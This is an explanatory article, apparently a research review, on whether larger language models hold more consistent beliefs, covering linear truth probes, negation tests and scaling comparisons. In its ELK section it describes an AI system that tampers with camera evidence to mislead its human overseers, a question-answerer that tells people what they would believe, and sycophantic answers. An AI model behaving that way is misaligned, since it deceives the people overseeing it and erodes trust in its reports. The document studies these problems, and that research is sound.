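# Whether larger language models have more consistent beliefs and more general representations of truth

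## What it would mean for a language model's beliefs to become more consistent with scale

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People use these models as sources of fact, and researchers often speak of what a model "believes" or "knows". These words fit less well when a model's answer changes with the wording of the prompt. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the painter Anne Redpath, who died in Edinburgh. A model might complete "Anne Redpath passed away in" with Edinburgh but "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with London, even though the two sentences mean the same thing.

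One pair of answers is not enough to tell what such a model believes. It may have stored the right city but fail to retrieve it when the phrasing is unusual. It may have a credence of 0.55 in Edinburgh and 0.45 in London, so that a small change in wording can change its answer. Or it may have no belief about where Redpath died, and have learned only which city names tend to follow which phrases. Hagström and colleagues argue that good scores on factual tests may not measure true factual knowledge, since models fail to reproduce a fact when the prompt is rephrased.

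Models have grown enormously, though, and the trouble might simply be a symptom of small ones.

### Why it matters whether there is a definite belief

AI safety researchers care about this because they want to get a model to report what it knows, including things people cannot check for themselves. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after any given sequence of actions, and the system then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to a human. The video can look the same whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it and tampered with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. But to predict the faked footage, the predictor must have represented the tampering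 somewhere in its computation, so it seems fair to say that it "knows" about it. The task is to train the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?" from that knowledge.

The obvious method is to train a question-answerer on questions that people can answer with confidence and hope that it answers the rest honestly too. But two different kinds of question-answerer would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's picture of the room into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers match wherever people judge correctly and differ when the video is misleading.

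ARC, the research centre behind the vault story, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which presupposes that the AI has such a model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the AI, in some sense, knows and believes things about its environment. Its main theorem shows that, under this assumption, no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if every piece of feedback is correct. The Redpath case suggests that the assumption itself may fail for some questions, because the AI may have no belief for a direct translator to translate.

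Christiano and colleagues recognised this gap and worked around it. They don't formally define knowledge, and they consider only cases where a person can recognise it without much doubt. One of their informal criteria is that some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking helps the AI do well at its training task. The fact that the camera was tampered with easily meets this criterion, but the place where a little-documented painter died might not, because a model can predict text about her fairly well from loose associations with Scotland and with painters.

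### Looking for a belief inside a model

Researchers can partly test whether such a feature exists by inspecting a model's internals. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers using information from earlier tokens. The list at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), an activation holds 8,192 numbers. Information flows only forward through the text, so an activation can reflect a whole sentence only at or after the sentence's last token.

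Suppose that a researcher feeds a model several hundred statements, half of them true, and saves the activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that gives each activation a score:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. One way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. Another is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights so that the scores predict the labels as well as possible. In both cases w defines a direction in the space of activations, called the truth direction, and the score measures how far along it a statement lies. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues compared both methods across layers of Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) and chose logistic regression at layer 33.

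Linear probes are appealing because they are too simple to compute facts about geography or medicine. If a probe separates true statements from false ones, the model must already represent whatever distinguishes them. This is still weaker evidence of belief than it looks, because a probe will pick up anything that separates the labelled examples. That might be truth or something that usually correlates with it, such as how often people repeat a claim.

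Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. For example, suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.6 to "Oslo is in Norway", which are true, and 0.7 to "Oslo is in Sweden" and 0.2 to "Paris is in Spain", which are false. The probe orders three of the four true-false pairs correctly, failing only on the two Oslo statements, so its AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a high AUROC does not mean that the scores are good measures of confidence.

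An AUROC far below 0.5 is also informative. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. In that setting, a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as a lie. On ordinary statements, the probe's AUROC was about 0.28, so it scored the false statement above the true one in roughly 72% of pairs. This means the probe had found something related to truth, but with the direction reversed.

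The type of model also matters. A base model has had only its initial training on text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions if that is how such a document would probably continue. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, typically through instruction tuning (further training on sample requests and good replies) and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. When a base model completes the sentence about Redpath's death, it estimates what some writer would put next, and that writer may be mistaken or writing fiction. An assistant answers in a more consistent voice, which makes it more tempting to say that it has beliefs, but its training may also have taught it to agree with the user.

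### Two hypotheses about growth

A model's belief is determinate if there is a fact about what the model believes, meaning that one assignment of belief fits it clearly better than the alternatives. The idea that determinate beliefs arise as models grow may be called the emergence hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a small model has separate habits for different phrasings of a fact, while a larger model stores the fact once, in a form it can use for any phrasing. Storing the fact once is plausibly a more efficient way to predict text than learning a separate habit for each phrase.

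*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) finds experimentally that an observer can usefully describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and that this description works much less well for weaker models. A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Friedl and colleagues rely on, provides some theoretical support. If an agent performs close to optimally under every change in its environment, its internal model must approach the true one, for almost all environments in which its reward suitably depends on the world. This condition is extremely demanding, and the theorem covers only settings where the agent's decisions affect nothing beyond its own reward. The theorem also concerns performance rather than size, so it does not guarantee that making a model larger will by itself make its internal model more accurate.

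The persistence hypothesis holds that inconsistency is a stable feature of language models, which scale reduces or shifts but does not eliminate. Models learn to predict text by many people who disagree, and this does not obviously require a single consistent set of opinions. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, describe a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The belief about Oslo is more fragile because the model has not ruled out a competing claim. They measure a belief's stability by supposing, one at a time, other claims that the model does not reject, and counting how often the belief survives. In the twelve post-trained models they tested, the strength of a belief typically explained less than half of the variation in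 its stability. A larger model might therefore become more confident of a fact even though its belief remains unstable.

The hypotheses predict different relationships between consistency and model size. If models develop determinate beliefs as they grow, their consistency should approach 1 on obscure questions as well as familiar ones. If inconsistency persists, consistency should level off below 1 or improve only on easy questions.

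That last pattern is easy to miss in an average. In a test of 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, for example, consistency might climb from 0.70 to 0.95 on the easy questions as models grow, but stay at 0.50 on the hard ones. The overall figure would rise from 0.66 to 0.86, which looks like steady progress towards 1, but it could not pass 0.90 without improvement on the hard questions. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports a split of this kind for the Qwen3 family of models, tested at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. It measures how much of a model's error comes from random variation between attempts rather than a steady wrong answer. On easy questions, that share fell with size. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Accuracy improved fastest on those same hardest questions, so a gain in accuracy is not evidence enough of a gain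 in consistency.

The other two curves, a slow climb to 1 and a plateau below it, are hard to tell apart in practice. Hagström and colleagues tested four sizes of the LLaMA model, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and found that consistency improved with diminishing returns. Either curve would look like that over four points. The test itself can also keep a model's score below 1. One question in that study, about where a person was born, allowed both "Glasgow" and "Scotland" as answers. A model that answered "Glasgow" to one wording and "Scotland" to another would count as inconsistent, even though the two answers are compatible. A model can also score as perfectly consistent without knowing anything, by answering "Edinburgh" to every question.

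### What "larger" can mean

A "larger" model is, most literally, one with more parameters. It may also have seen more training data, which could matter more for a fact like Redpath's place of death, since extra parameters don't help if the text never mentioned the fact. Often "larger" is shorthand for more capable, meaning better at general benchmarks, and a model can improve at those without gaining parameters. Smolin and Wilder order their models by a capability index of this kind. A model can also get more post-training, or more room to reason in writing before it answers, which Hägele and colleagues treat as a further axis of scale. They call size an "imperfect proxy for intelligence".

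Most studies vary several of these at once. A ranking by capability compares models from different makers, with different data and post-training, so a clean trend does not show which difference caused it. Models in a single maker's family differ in fewer ways, but a trend in one family may not hold in another. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports how often models go along with a belief that someone expresses in the prompt, with separate results for base and post-trained models. In the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, bigger models tended to go along less often. The post-trained Qwen3 models mostly went along at a high rate regardless of size.

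Post-training can matter more than model size. Ying and colleagues took probes that had learned to separate ordinary true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic answers, in which a model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. After post-training, it was 0.59 for the smaller model and 0.62 for the larger. Post-training therefore lowered the AUROC by 0.12 to 0.15, while the difference between the two sizes was at most 0.03. The two post-trained models come from different Llama releases, so this comparison is not perfectly clean.

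"Consistent belief" can refer to at least six properties, and scale could improve one without improving another. True and false statements may be linearly separable in the model's activations. A probe trained to detect truth in one kind of statement may work on other kinds. A model may give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question. Its answers to related questions may be logically consistent, so that if it places a painter's death in Edinburgh, it also places it in Scotland. A single credence may predict many different answers and decisions. Finally, an answer may stay the same after added context, a user's objection or a second round of reasoning.

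## Linear separation of true and false statements in larger models

Linear separability is the easiest of these properties to test. A model represents truth linearly for a set of statements if a flat boundary separates its activations for the true statements from those for the false ones. This alone is a weak condition, because when each activation has 8,192 numbers, a linear probe can almost always separate a few hundred statements perfectly, even with random labels. The probe's score is therefore informative only on new statements. The claim about scale is stronger because it requires larger models to have a truth direction that works across topics and sentence forms, and smaller models to lack one.

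That claim goes back to *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which compares versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 model with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). It concludes that linear representations of truth "emerge with scale".

### The mass-mean probe

Marks and Tegmark favour the probe that uses the difference between average activations, which they call a mass-mean probe:

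θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = σ(θ · x)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations for true and false statements, x is the activation of a new statement, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Marks and Tegmark first subtract each dataset's average activation, so a positive θ · x counts as "true".

Logistic regression can find a different direction from the mass-mean direction in the same data, because it is fitted only to separate the two groups. Suppose that an activation has just two numbers. Truth contributes t × (1, 0), where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and sentence length, which is unrelated to truth, contributes f × (1, 1). A statement's activation is then (t + f, f). Sentence length averages out between the two groups, so the mass-mean direction is (2, 0), which points the same way as the truth direction. But a classifier does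 better by subtracting the second number from the first, since (t + f) − f = t, so logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1). This direction works very well for classification but less well for intervention. Because (1, −1) equals 2 × (1, 0) minus (1, 1), pushing an activation along it to make a false statement look true also makes the sentence look shorter.

Marks and Tegmark correct for this kind of interference when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. The corrected probe is p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where the covariance matrix Σ describes how the numbers in an activation vary together. They prove that logistic regression finds the same corrected direction if the activations for true and false statements are normally distributed with the same covariance. When the test statements come from a different dataset, they leave θ uncorrected. *How Context Shapes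 Truth* (2026) compares probe types and reports the highest accuracy for logistic regression and a similar linear method, and reasonable accuracy for mass-mean probes.

### Three sizes of LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements that the models very likely understand. One dataset has statements about which country a city is in ("The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine"), and another has statements about what Spanish words mean. Two more compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, one with 1,980 statements of the form "x is larger than y" and the other with 1,980 of the form "x is smaller than y". Other datasets negate the city and translation statements, or join two city statements with "and" or "or". Three messier datasets from earlier work serve as harder tests.

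To decide where in the text to read activations, they gave the models a prompt that ended by asking whether Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true. In the 13B model, replacing the activation at the statement's last word or its full stop moved the answer towards TRUE, so the model seems to gather information about the whole statement there.

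They plotted these activations using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. PCA doesn't use the true/false labels, so a visible split between true and false statements means that truth, or something correlated with it, accounts for much of the variation. For the number comparisons, statements in the 7B model clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for larger-than and smaller-than statements. In the 70B model, both kinds separated along a common direction.

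Probes also transferred better in the larger models. At 13B and 70B, probes trained only on number comparisons, both "larger" and "smaller", labelled over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, which shared vocabulary can't explain. This held for every training method Marks and Tegmark used.

Another of their transfer results is much less impressive. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) quotes the published accuracy of mass-mean probes trained on larger-than statements and tested on smaller-than ones, which was 0.07 at 13B and 0.55 at 70B. Half of the statements are true, so guessing would give 0.5, and the 70B probe did barely better than that. A classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.00 on the same test. Such a classifier can do well on larger-than statements by learning that a big number in first place means "true", but that rule gets the smaller-than statements backwards. The 13B probe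 behaves almost as if it had learned the same rule.

### Truth and close association

Marks and Tegmark explain these patterns by two competing features, truth and a second feature that correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another. For cities, they suggest the second feature is "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false. For number comparisons, the second feature might be whether the first number is bigger.

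A little algebra shows how the relative strength of the two features could produce every pattern in the plots. Let truth shift an activation by a or −a along one axis, and let association shift it by b or −b along a perpendicular axis. True city statements then sit at (a, b) and false ones at (−a, −b), so their mass-mean direction is (2a, 2b). True negated statements such as "Beijing is not in Poland" lack the association, so they sit at (a, −b), and the mass-mean direction for negated statements is (2a, −2b). The cosine of the angle between the two directions is

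(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

which is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If association is three times as strong as truth, the cosine is −0.8, and a probe trained on one dataset gets the other backwards. If the features are equally strong, the cosine is 0 and the probe does no better than chance. If truth is three times as strong, the cosine is 0.8 and the probe transfers well. The same sums show why probes generalise better after training on statements together with their opposites, as Marks and Tegmark found. Averaging (2a, 2b) and (2a, −2b) gives (2a, 0), and association drops out.

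On this account, the 13B model may represent truth, but more weakly than the competing feature. PCA shows only the strongest sources of variation, so it would miss a weak feature. The plots are therefore good evidence that truth becomes more prominent with size, but weaker evidence that it is absent from smaller models. The transfer score of 0.55 also suggests that truth was not clearly the stronger feature even at 70B, at least for number comparisons, although the plot makes it look dominant.

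A similar change occurs across the layers of the 13B model. In early layers, the direction that separates true from false city statements is opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions become perpendicular in later layers, and later still they line up. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also finds that how well probes transfer depends on the layer, so any comparison between model sizes depends partly on which layer the researchers read in each.

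### Truth and probable text

A probe might instead detect how probable a text is. True sentences are usually more probable than false ones, and larger models predict text better, so a signal for probability could strengthen with size and be mistaken for a signal for truth. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it is 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for translations. For negated statements, the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89, because France is still the model's most likely completion of "The city of Paris is not in".

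Marks and Tegmark used the reversal as a control. They had a language model write 10,000 passages of nonfactual text, then trained probes to detect whether each passage ended in the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the translations but worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where probable statements tend to be false. By contrast, adding negated statements about cities to a truth probe's training data improved its accuracy on negated translations, where probable statements also tend to be false. LLaMA-2 therefore represents something about truth beyond how likely the text is.

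The control does not separate truth from what people commonly believe, because all the curated statements are simple and uncontroversial. That matters for a case like the diamond in the vault, where everyone who watches the faked video believes something false. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements don't distinguish truth from common belief, and that they studied only one family of models.

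### Whether the directions control answers

A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along each probe's direction and measured the effect on the model's answers. Their prompt contains two Spanish translations labeled TRUE and FALSE, followed by a new translation for the model to label. They recorded the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE for each new statement, then repeated the measurement after adding the direction to the activations of false statements. They scaled the shift so that it would move the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one.

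They express the result as a normalized indirect effect (NIE):

NIE = (shifted false − false) / (true − false)

Each term is an average of the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. Suppose the average is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.1. The NIE is then (0.1 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.5, because the shift has moved the average halfway from its value for false statements to its value for true ones. An NIE of 0 means the shift has no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The reverse experiment subtracts the direction from true statements and measures how far the model moves towards FALSE.

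| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
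| Larger than | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

How much model size matters depends on the probing method. The direction that logistic regression finds from city statements has little effect at 13B (0.13 and 0.19) and a large one at 70B (0.55 and 0.99). The mass-mean direction from the same statements already has a strong effect at 13B (0.77 and 0.90), and at 70B its effect is weaker in one experiment and about the same in the other (0.58 and 0.89). When negated city statements are added to the training data, the mass-mean results hardly change with size. Among the mass-mean probes, only the one trained on both kinds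 of number comparison improves clearly with size in both experiments.

The 13B model already had a direction that strongly influenced its answers, but logistic regression mostly missed it. The causal results suggest only that the direction becomes easier to find in a larger model, not that it first appears there.

Part of the jump for logistic regression may come from how Marks and Tegmark scale the shifts. They scale each shift to close the gap between the average false and the average true statement on the probe's own score. This makes the logistic-regression shift shorter than the mass-mean shift by a factor equal to the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the directions are 60 degrees apart, the logistic-regression shift is half as long. The two methods may give similar results at 70B because they find more similar directions in that model.

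Marks and Tegmark measured these effects only on translations, which creates further problems. Truth and probability almost coincide in these statements, and the mass-mean direction for probable text scores 0.70 and 0.54 at 13B, so some of the effect of the truth directions may come from probability. Unlike the smaller models, the 70B model does not gather information about translations at the full stop, although it does so for cities. The shifts may therefore miss the place where the 70B model stores this information, which would understate the effect of size. The table also has no figures for the 7B model, whose plots looked least like a representation of truth.

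*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) found that a single direction can control answers in small models too. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters judged simple factual statements, and intervening on one direction switched at least 98.6% of the answers in every model. Yu and colleagues also searched for sets of perpendicular directions, intended to switch the answer when combined in any positive mixture, and had less success in the smallest models. With five directions, the success rate was above 97% in the three models with 7 billion parameters or more, but 65% in the 3-billion Qwen model and 27% in the 2-billion Gemma model. Because this search optimised sets of directions to switch answers, its success is weaker evidence of a natural truth representation than a direction found from labels alone would be.

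### How training could produce a truth direction

Plenty of text is false, so it isn't obvious why a program that predicts text should represent truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that it does so because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. They checked this pattern in 2,913 news articles annotated for which events had definitely happened and which definitely had not. About 2.1% of the events had not happened, and two such events appeared together in an article about twice as often as they would by chance.

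They then built a toy world with this property. Each training example consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that notices that the first pair is false can tell that the second attribute will be random, and can spread its prediction over many options. If there are very many attributes, this lowers its average prediction error by

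−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The saving is one bit per example if half of the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are true.

In a transformer with one layer, the truth direction forms as follows:

1. The model memorises the facts. When it reads "France", it adds a prediction of "Paris" to the activation, and it also learns to subtract the marker for "France".
2. It learns the reverse mapping. When it reads "Paris", it adds the marker for "France" and subtracts the prediction of "Paris".
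3. Attention combines the two contributions. For "France, Paris" they cancel. For "France, Rome" they leave four components, namely minus "France", plus "Italy", plus "Paris" and minus "Rome". If each has size 1, the leftover has a squared length of 4 instead of 0.
4. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each activation to a fixed length, turns this difference in length into a difference in direction. Suppose that the rest of the activation has a squared length of 5, including a constant position marker of size 1. The total length is √5, or about 2.24, for the true pair and √9, or 3, for the false one. After rescaling, the marker is 0.45 for the true pair and 0.33 for the false one, and a linear probe can read off the difference.

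The rescaling also makes the model more confident in its prediction of the second attribute after a true pair. Ravfogel and colleagues trained another version in which every parameter could change, on 512 facts with 99% of the examples true. This version memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but true and false examples became linearly separable only after about 7,500.

This account predicts only a limited dependence on size. Separation appeared with one, two or three layers, with different numbers of facts, and at every width except the smallest, where activations had 32 numbers. This suggests that separation requires a minimum size and enough training, but gives no reason for it to keep improving beyond that size. Size could still help indirectly, since the mechanism needs memorised facts and larger models generally memorise more. But the toy world contains only one kind of fact,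 so it can't show why larger models would have a direction that separates true from false statements across many kinds of fact.

Real models partly fit this account. In Llama 3 8B, a linear classifier separates true from false statements about which language a person speaks with over 95% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested public training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B, an open model. They gave it sequences of statements that were either all true or all false and trained a probe to tell which kind it had just read. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.47 after 1,000 training steps to 0.75 after 20,000 and 0.83 at the end of training, while the model's size stayed the same. However, they found no sign that layer normalisation created the separation in Pythia. The separation built up gradually over many layers, so real models probably rely on other mechanisms as well.

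### Newer and larger models

No known study repeats the full LLaMA-2 comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, or on models above 70 billion parameters. The closest study, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), compares Llama models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B and finds better transfer to negated statements in the more capable ones.

Studies of smaller models mostly find that truth signals get stronger with size. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual model components that are most active on the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and used a vote among the best of them to choose answers. Average accuracy on ten datasets rose from 66.0% in the 7B version of Llama 2 to 70.2% in the 13B version, and from 70.3% to 78.4% between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Accuracy also rose, by 2.5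 and 2.8 percentage points, when the answer was chosen by the probability the model assigned to it, so some of the gain probably reflects greater knowledge in the larger models.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) suggests that a model's knowledge matters more directly than its parameter count. It measures the gap between how well a single axis and the fuller activation separate true from false statements in 14 models from six families. Within a family, the gap generally shrinks as knowledge of the tested facts increases, but families differ even at similar levels of knowledge. Post-training may also matter, since the gap in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was 0.098 for the base model and 0.007 for the instruction-tuned one, although the tuned model's knowledge of the facts was slightly lower (34% against 36%).

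Results for probes that detect deception, a related but different target, are more mixed. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes performed at chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70 to 80% accuracy in those above 7 billion. But *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes are nearly perfect on unaltered text at every size of Gemma 3 from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and that changes in writing style disrupt them more in the larger models.

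## Transfer of truth probes across negation and logical form

Inserting "not" into a sentence is a simple way to test what a truth probe has learned. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" depend on the same fact and share almost all their words, but one is true and the other false. A probe that detects truth should score the first well above the second, while one that detects only what Marks and Tegmark call close association will score them about equally and will score false negated statements above true ones.

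If larger models pass this test where smaller ones fail, that supports the emergence hypothesis, provided that size is what makes the difference.

### The first failures

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to recognise true statements from a language model's activations, and reported good accuracy even on topics outside the training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model with about 30 billion parameters. The rebuilt probes also did well on new topics. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on negated statements about science and about companies, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, but five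 of the six probes scored lower.

Levinstein and Herrmann next added the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. The new probes were thus trained on every science fact in its affirmative form and on many sentences with "not", but they still did poorly on the negated science statements.

They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. More varied training data might fix the problem with negation, but they also worried that a probe might detect common belief instead of truth. This is hard to rule out, because researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence. A probe for common belief would also pass the negation test, since "Paris is not in France" is neither true nor widely believed.

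The failed test was evidence against the probes, and Levinstein and Herrmann did not conclude from it that language models lack beliefs. They argued that tracking the truth is often useful for achieving other goals, and that whether language models do it is largely an empirical question.

### A direction that flips with "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure by two directions in activation space. They took true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, chemical symbols and the classes of animals, and made a negated version of each. They then approximated the activation of every statement as

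a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for that topic and polarity, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does so only when the statements are affirmative, and its sense reverses when they contain "not". Bürger and colleagues chose the two vectors to make the approximation as close as possible.

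Suppose an activation has only two numbers, t_G is (1, 0), and t_P is (0, 2). A researcher subtracts μ and then trains a mass-mean probe on the two affirmative statements below. The average true activation minus the average false one is (2, 4), which points in the same direction as (1, 2).

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 |
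| Paris is in Poland | No | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Poland | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe easily separates true affirmative statements from false ones, and it ranks false negated statements above true ones. Yet in all four activations, the first number indicates whether the statement is true. Training on all four statements would produce the direction (2, 0), which ranks them correctly.

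Close association would behave just like t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, a probe trained only on affirmative statements passes the test when t_G is longer than t_P and fails when it is shorter. So a failure doesn't mean the model has no general truth direction.

The same arithmetic may explain why adding some negated statements did not fix Levinstein and Herrmann's probes. If a share q of the training statements contain "not", the mass-mean direction is proportional to t_G + (1 − 2q) t_P. With one negated statement in twelve, roughly the proportion in their second test, the polarity-sensitive part, t_P, keeps five-sixths of its weight. This explanation is only suggestive, because their probes were small neural networks rather than mass-mean probes.

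In the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B, the general truth direction t_G separated true from false statements of both polarities with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC of the polarity-sensitive direction t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, even on topics that Bürger and colleagues had left out when estimating it. They found a similar pair of directions in the base model and in four other models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Within that range, a general truth direction does not seem to require a large model.

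### Which models pass

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* applies the negation test to a series of Llama models, using much the same statements. For each of the six topics, the researchers trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on their negations. The facts were identical, so only the wording could cause a failure. They used four types of probe: mass-mean, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups) and a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

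| Model | Parameters | Successful topics, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 7 billion | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | at least 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 8 billion | 4 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 13 billion | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 70 billion | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 70 billion | 6 |

A flexible enough probe might build a distinction that the model does not make. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four types of probe on statements about animals. The AUROC on held-out statements was between 0.50 and 0.58, depending on the type of probe. With the real weights, it was 1.0 for all four. The separation must therefore come from the model's training. But the control involved just one topic and did not test negation, so it can't show that the separated property is truth. A model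 that had learned only which animals go with which classes would give the same result.

### Is the probe or the model at fault?

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* argues from these results that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes. The same four types of probe fail on Llama-2-7B and succeed on the largest model, so the difference must lie in the models. The choice of probe hardly matters from the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards. The paper concludes that only the more capable models represent truth consistently across negation.

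The first step of this argument is sound, but the conclusion goes too far, because a probe's failure can come from its training data as well as from the model or the type of probe. In the worked example, the model represents truth, but the probe misses it because affirmative statements alone cannot distinguish t_G from t_G + t_P. Llama-2-13B is a real example. Probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on two of its six topics, but Bürger and colleagues found a general truth direction in its chat version by training on both affirmative and negated statements. They did not test Llama-2-7B, which may lack such a direction or have only a weak one.

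Counting successes also makes the change between models look more abrupt than it may be. An AUROC of 0.51 counts as a success, although a probe with that score is useless. Suppose that t_G has length g, t_P has length k, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 blurs each coordinate. The affirmative-only probe's AUROC on negated statements is then

Φ(√2 (g² − k²) / √(g² + k²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If k is 2, raising g from 1.8 to 2.2 moves the AUROC from 0.34 to 0.66. The topic goes from failure to success because one direction has become slightly stronger than the other. A count that rises from zero to six is thus compatible with a gradual strengthening of t_G in models that had it all along.

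### Parameters or training

Larger models do somewhat better than smaller ones of the same generation. Llama-2-13B succeeds on four more topics than Llama-2-7B, and Llama-3.1-70B succeeds on one or two more than Llama-3.1-8B. Across generations, the relationship largely disappears. Llama-3.1-8B matches Llama-2-13B with about 40% fewer parameters. Mistral-7B succeeds on at least four topics, while Llama-2-7B, which is about the same size, succeeds on none.

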